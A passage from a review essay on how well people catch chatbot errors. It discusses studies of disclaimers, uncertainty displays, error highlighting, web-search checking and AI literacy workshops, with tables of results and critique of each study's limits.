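The notices also differed. The American one appeared with every answer and was about false information, while the German one appeared once and was about the chatbot's data. Of the German participants, 55% failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention does not fully explain it. Trust was much more strongly related to participants' existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer (effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.07).

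The same researchers then showed 1,059 people the sunscreen information and said it came from either a chatbot or a scientist. People found it somewhat less credible when it was attributed to the chatbot, rating it 5.0 out of 7 instead of 5.4. They evidently had some doubts about chatbots even without a disclaimer, which may be one reason a general reminder adds so little.

A warning can also change behaviour without making people more critical. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who used a maths program with a cartoon fox as tutor. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. The warned students asked for more hints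 (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but the two groups did not differ significantly in error rates or time taken.

The tutor's hints were all correct, so the study can't show whether the warning would have helped students catch an error. Still, it is odd that students responded to a warning about the tutor by asking it for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or that the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. If the second explanation is right, the warning may have weakened students' confidence in themselves more than in the tutor.

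### Uncertain wording and shorter replies

A warning that applies to every answer doesn't help users choose which ones to check. In the 2026 follow-up to their statistics study, Li and colleagues tested two changes to a teaching chatbot. One made it express uncertainty in every reply, and the other made its replies shorter.

When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need a more credible signal, and help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Mixed effects are predictable when the signal never varies, because learners have as much reason to ignore a right reply as a wrong one. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording varied with the model's confidence.

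Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies, but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. This fits the idea that long replies overload readers, at least for errors they can find by reasoning. Readers with less text can check each step more closely and see when a conclusion doesn't follow, but a shorter reply doesn't make a false date look less plausible.

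### Marking the doubtful parts

A more specific approach is to show which parts of an answer may be wrong. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that does this. After ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) answers a question, the prototype prompts the same model to act as an independent fact-checker and list any factual errors or subjective statements. The prototype highlights these passages and displays an overall confidence score. It also lists sources, but checks only that their links work. In early trials, this check removed about half of the sources ChatGPT had suggested.

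The researchers tested the program on 128 questions.

| ChatGPT's answer | Program marked a passage | Program marked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (38) | 24 | 14 |
| Right (90) | 28 | 62 |

Of the answers with a marked passage, 46% were wrong, compared with 18% of the rest, so the marks would help a user decide what to check first. But someone who trusted every unmarked answer would accept 14 of the 38 errors. The overall confidence score would help very little, because it averaged 83.8 for right answers and 82.4 for wrong ones.

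False alarms would be a bigger problem with a more accurate chatbot. If 10 of every 100 answers were wrong and the program performed equally well, it would mark about 34 answers, but only six of those would be wrong. Users might soon start ignoring the marks.

Leiser and colleagues did not measure whether HILL's marks changed which answers people accepted. The 17 people they surveyed were less critical of factual statements from HILL than from ChatGPT, although the same model writes the answers in both. The researchers recognise that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error.

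*SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, similarly warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers miss false claims that the model repeats every time, as does asking a chatbot the same question again. Even an accurate mark leaves the reader with work to do. *U-Lens* (2026), which presents an interface for long answers, divides this work into interpreting the uncertainty, evaluating it and deciding how to respond.

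*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how displays of uncertainty affect people's decisions. In the study, 192 American graduates without medical jobs saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words. All participants could open links or search the web before giving their own answers.

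| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words increased agreement with the model by about 6 percentage points, for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been confirmed, as the warning in *SpanUQ* would suggest, but the experiment did not test this.

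People who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that this display discourages independent checking. In their breakdown, however, people with the display searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, so most of the searches they skipped seem to have been on right answers. The display may have saved them some effort, but they still agreed with about half of the wrong answers.

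The study used the model's real uncertainty scores by design, and such scores often understate uncertainty when the answer is wrong. Participants may have responded sensibly to a poor signal, so the disappointing results don't show that readers would ignore reliable scores.

### Checking with a search engine

Search gives people information from outside the model, but they can misread it. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 young adults with computing backgrounds to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. Twenty-eight answers were right and two were wrong. Participants first relied on what they already knew, then judged the same answers again with ten Google results beside each one.

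With search results, they accepted 77% of the right answers instead of 70%. But they also accepted more of the wrong ones, an average of 1.5 of the two instead of 1.0, a change just short of statistical significance. They took about twice as long per answer, 82 seconds instead of 39. (The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of about 70% for wrong answers, but the reported results don't support it.)

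The details suggest that search often turned doubt into belief. Participants could mark an answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and Huang and Hong counted "not sure" as a rejection. In the first round, participants rejected an average of one answer each, or 15 in total. They marked only three of those as incorrect, so the other 12 must have been "not sure". With the search results, total rejections fell to eight.

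The search results helped so little because they did not clearly contradict ChatGPT's two errors. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that people have recovered from Alzheimer's disease in rare cases, and wrongly described tremor as common in the disease. The results linked tremor with Parkinson's disease but did not explicitly distinguish the two diseases on this point. Only three people rejected the tremor claim with search, though nobody had done so without it.

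Web pages usually describe what is true without listing every false claim someone might make, so a reader may find words that match a claim and take them as confirmation. A better query for the second error would be "Which diseases commonly cause tremor?", since its answer doesn't depend on the claim being true. Participants couldn't try this because the researchers had collected the search results in advance.

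Participants who opened more links rejected more of the wrong answers (a correlation of 0.63). On average, they opened 20 links for 30 answers, so for many answers they probably did no more than glance at the results page. Reading more pages may well help, but careful people may also be more likely both to open links and to spot errors. The study included only two wrong answers, so it is better evidence of how a search can mislead someone than of how often this happens.

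### Lessons in questioning answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 students without the training used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The students did not know that half of these prompts left out important information, which made vague or incomplete answers likely.

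| Measure | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students from the workshop rejected more of the poor prompts than the others did, and the difference for good prompts was small enough to be chance. But in a direct comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told good prompts from poor ones, so the workshop may partly have made students readier to reject any suggestion. The evidence on the chatbot's answers is stronger. Workshop students were more likely than the others to judge answers to good prompts correct and answers to poor ones incorrect.

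Rejecting suggestions can do harm if a student has nothing better to replace them with. When students who had not taken the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.3 points lower on the 20-point scale than when they kept it. The workshop group had no such drop.

The groups came from different classes, and the researchers could not assign students at random. They excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. More importantly, the poor answers were mainly vague or incomplete rather than false, and the workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources. The study shows that students can learn to question an unsatisfactory answer, but not that they would notice a detailed and confident false one.

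Clerc and colleagues cite a more direct test by Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

Another approach is to let students discover errors for themselves. In the course described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students write instructions for their own chatbots. If a separate model rates the instructions as unclear, incoherent or too vague, the system secretly rewrites the chatbot's replies so that they stay fluent but become wrong. This gives students a reason to test their chatbot carefully. But it could also teach them, wrongly, that clear instructions prevent errors, because the planted errors stop once the instructions are good enough. Real chatbots also invent facts in response to clear questions.

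### The objection that knowing is not enough

*I know very well, but all the same…* (4TU.Ethics, November 2026) argues that AI literacy won't protect people from chatbots, because the problem often lies in what they want rather than what they know. Its example is ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist. The secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had watched him build it and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

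The essay is about emotional attachment, but a similar argument applies to false answers in homework. A student may know that chatbots invent facts and still copy an answer at eleven at night, because checking it would mean going to bed later.

Some evidence supports this objection. In the French study, students' self-reported knowledge and attitudes did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, but not how much. It recommends that courses also address students' beliefs about AI's usefulness and costs.

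But the French workshop did change students' behaviour, at least two days later. Clerc and colleagues suggest that it made students more likely to act on the problems they noticed, which is plausible because they had practised revising prompts and continuing conversations. No group received the explanations without the practice, so the study can't show which part mattered.

Motivation may matter as well. Rewards and feedback made people more selective in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, whereas none of the uncertainty displays for medical questions did. But a reward probably does little for a beginner who can't tell that an answer is wrong. In the original statistics study, most errors went unreported despite a bonus.
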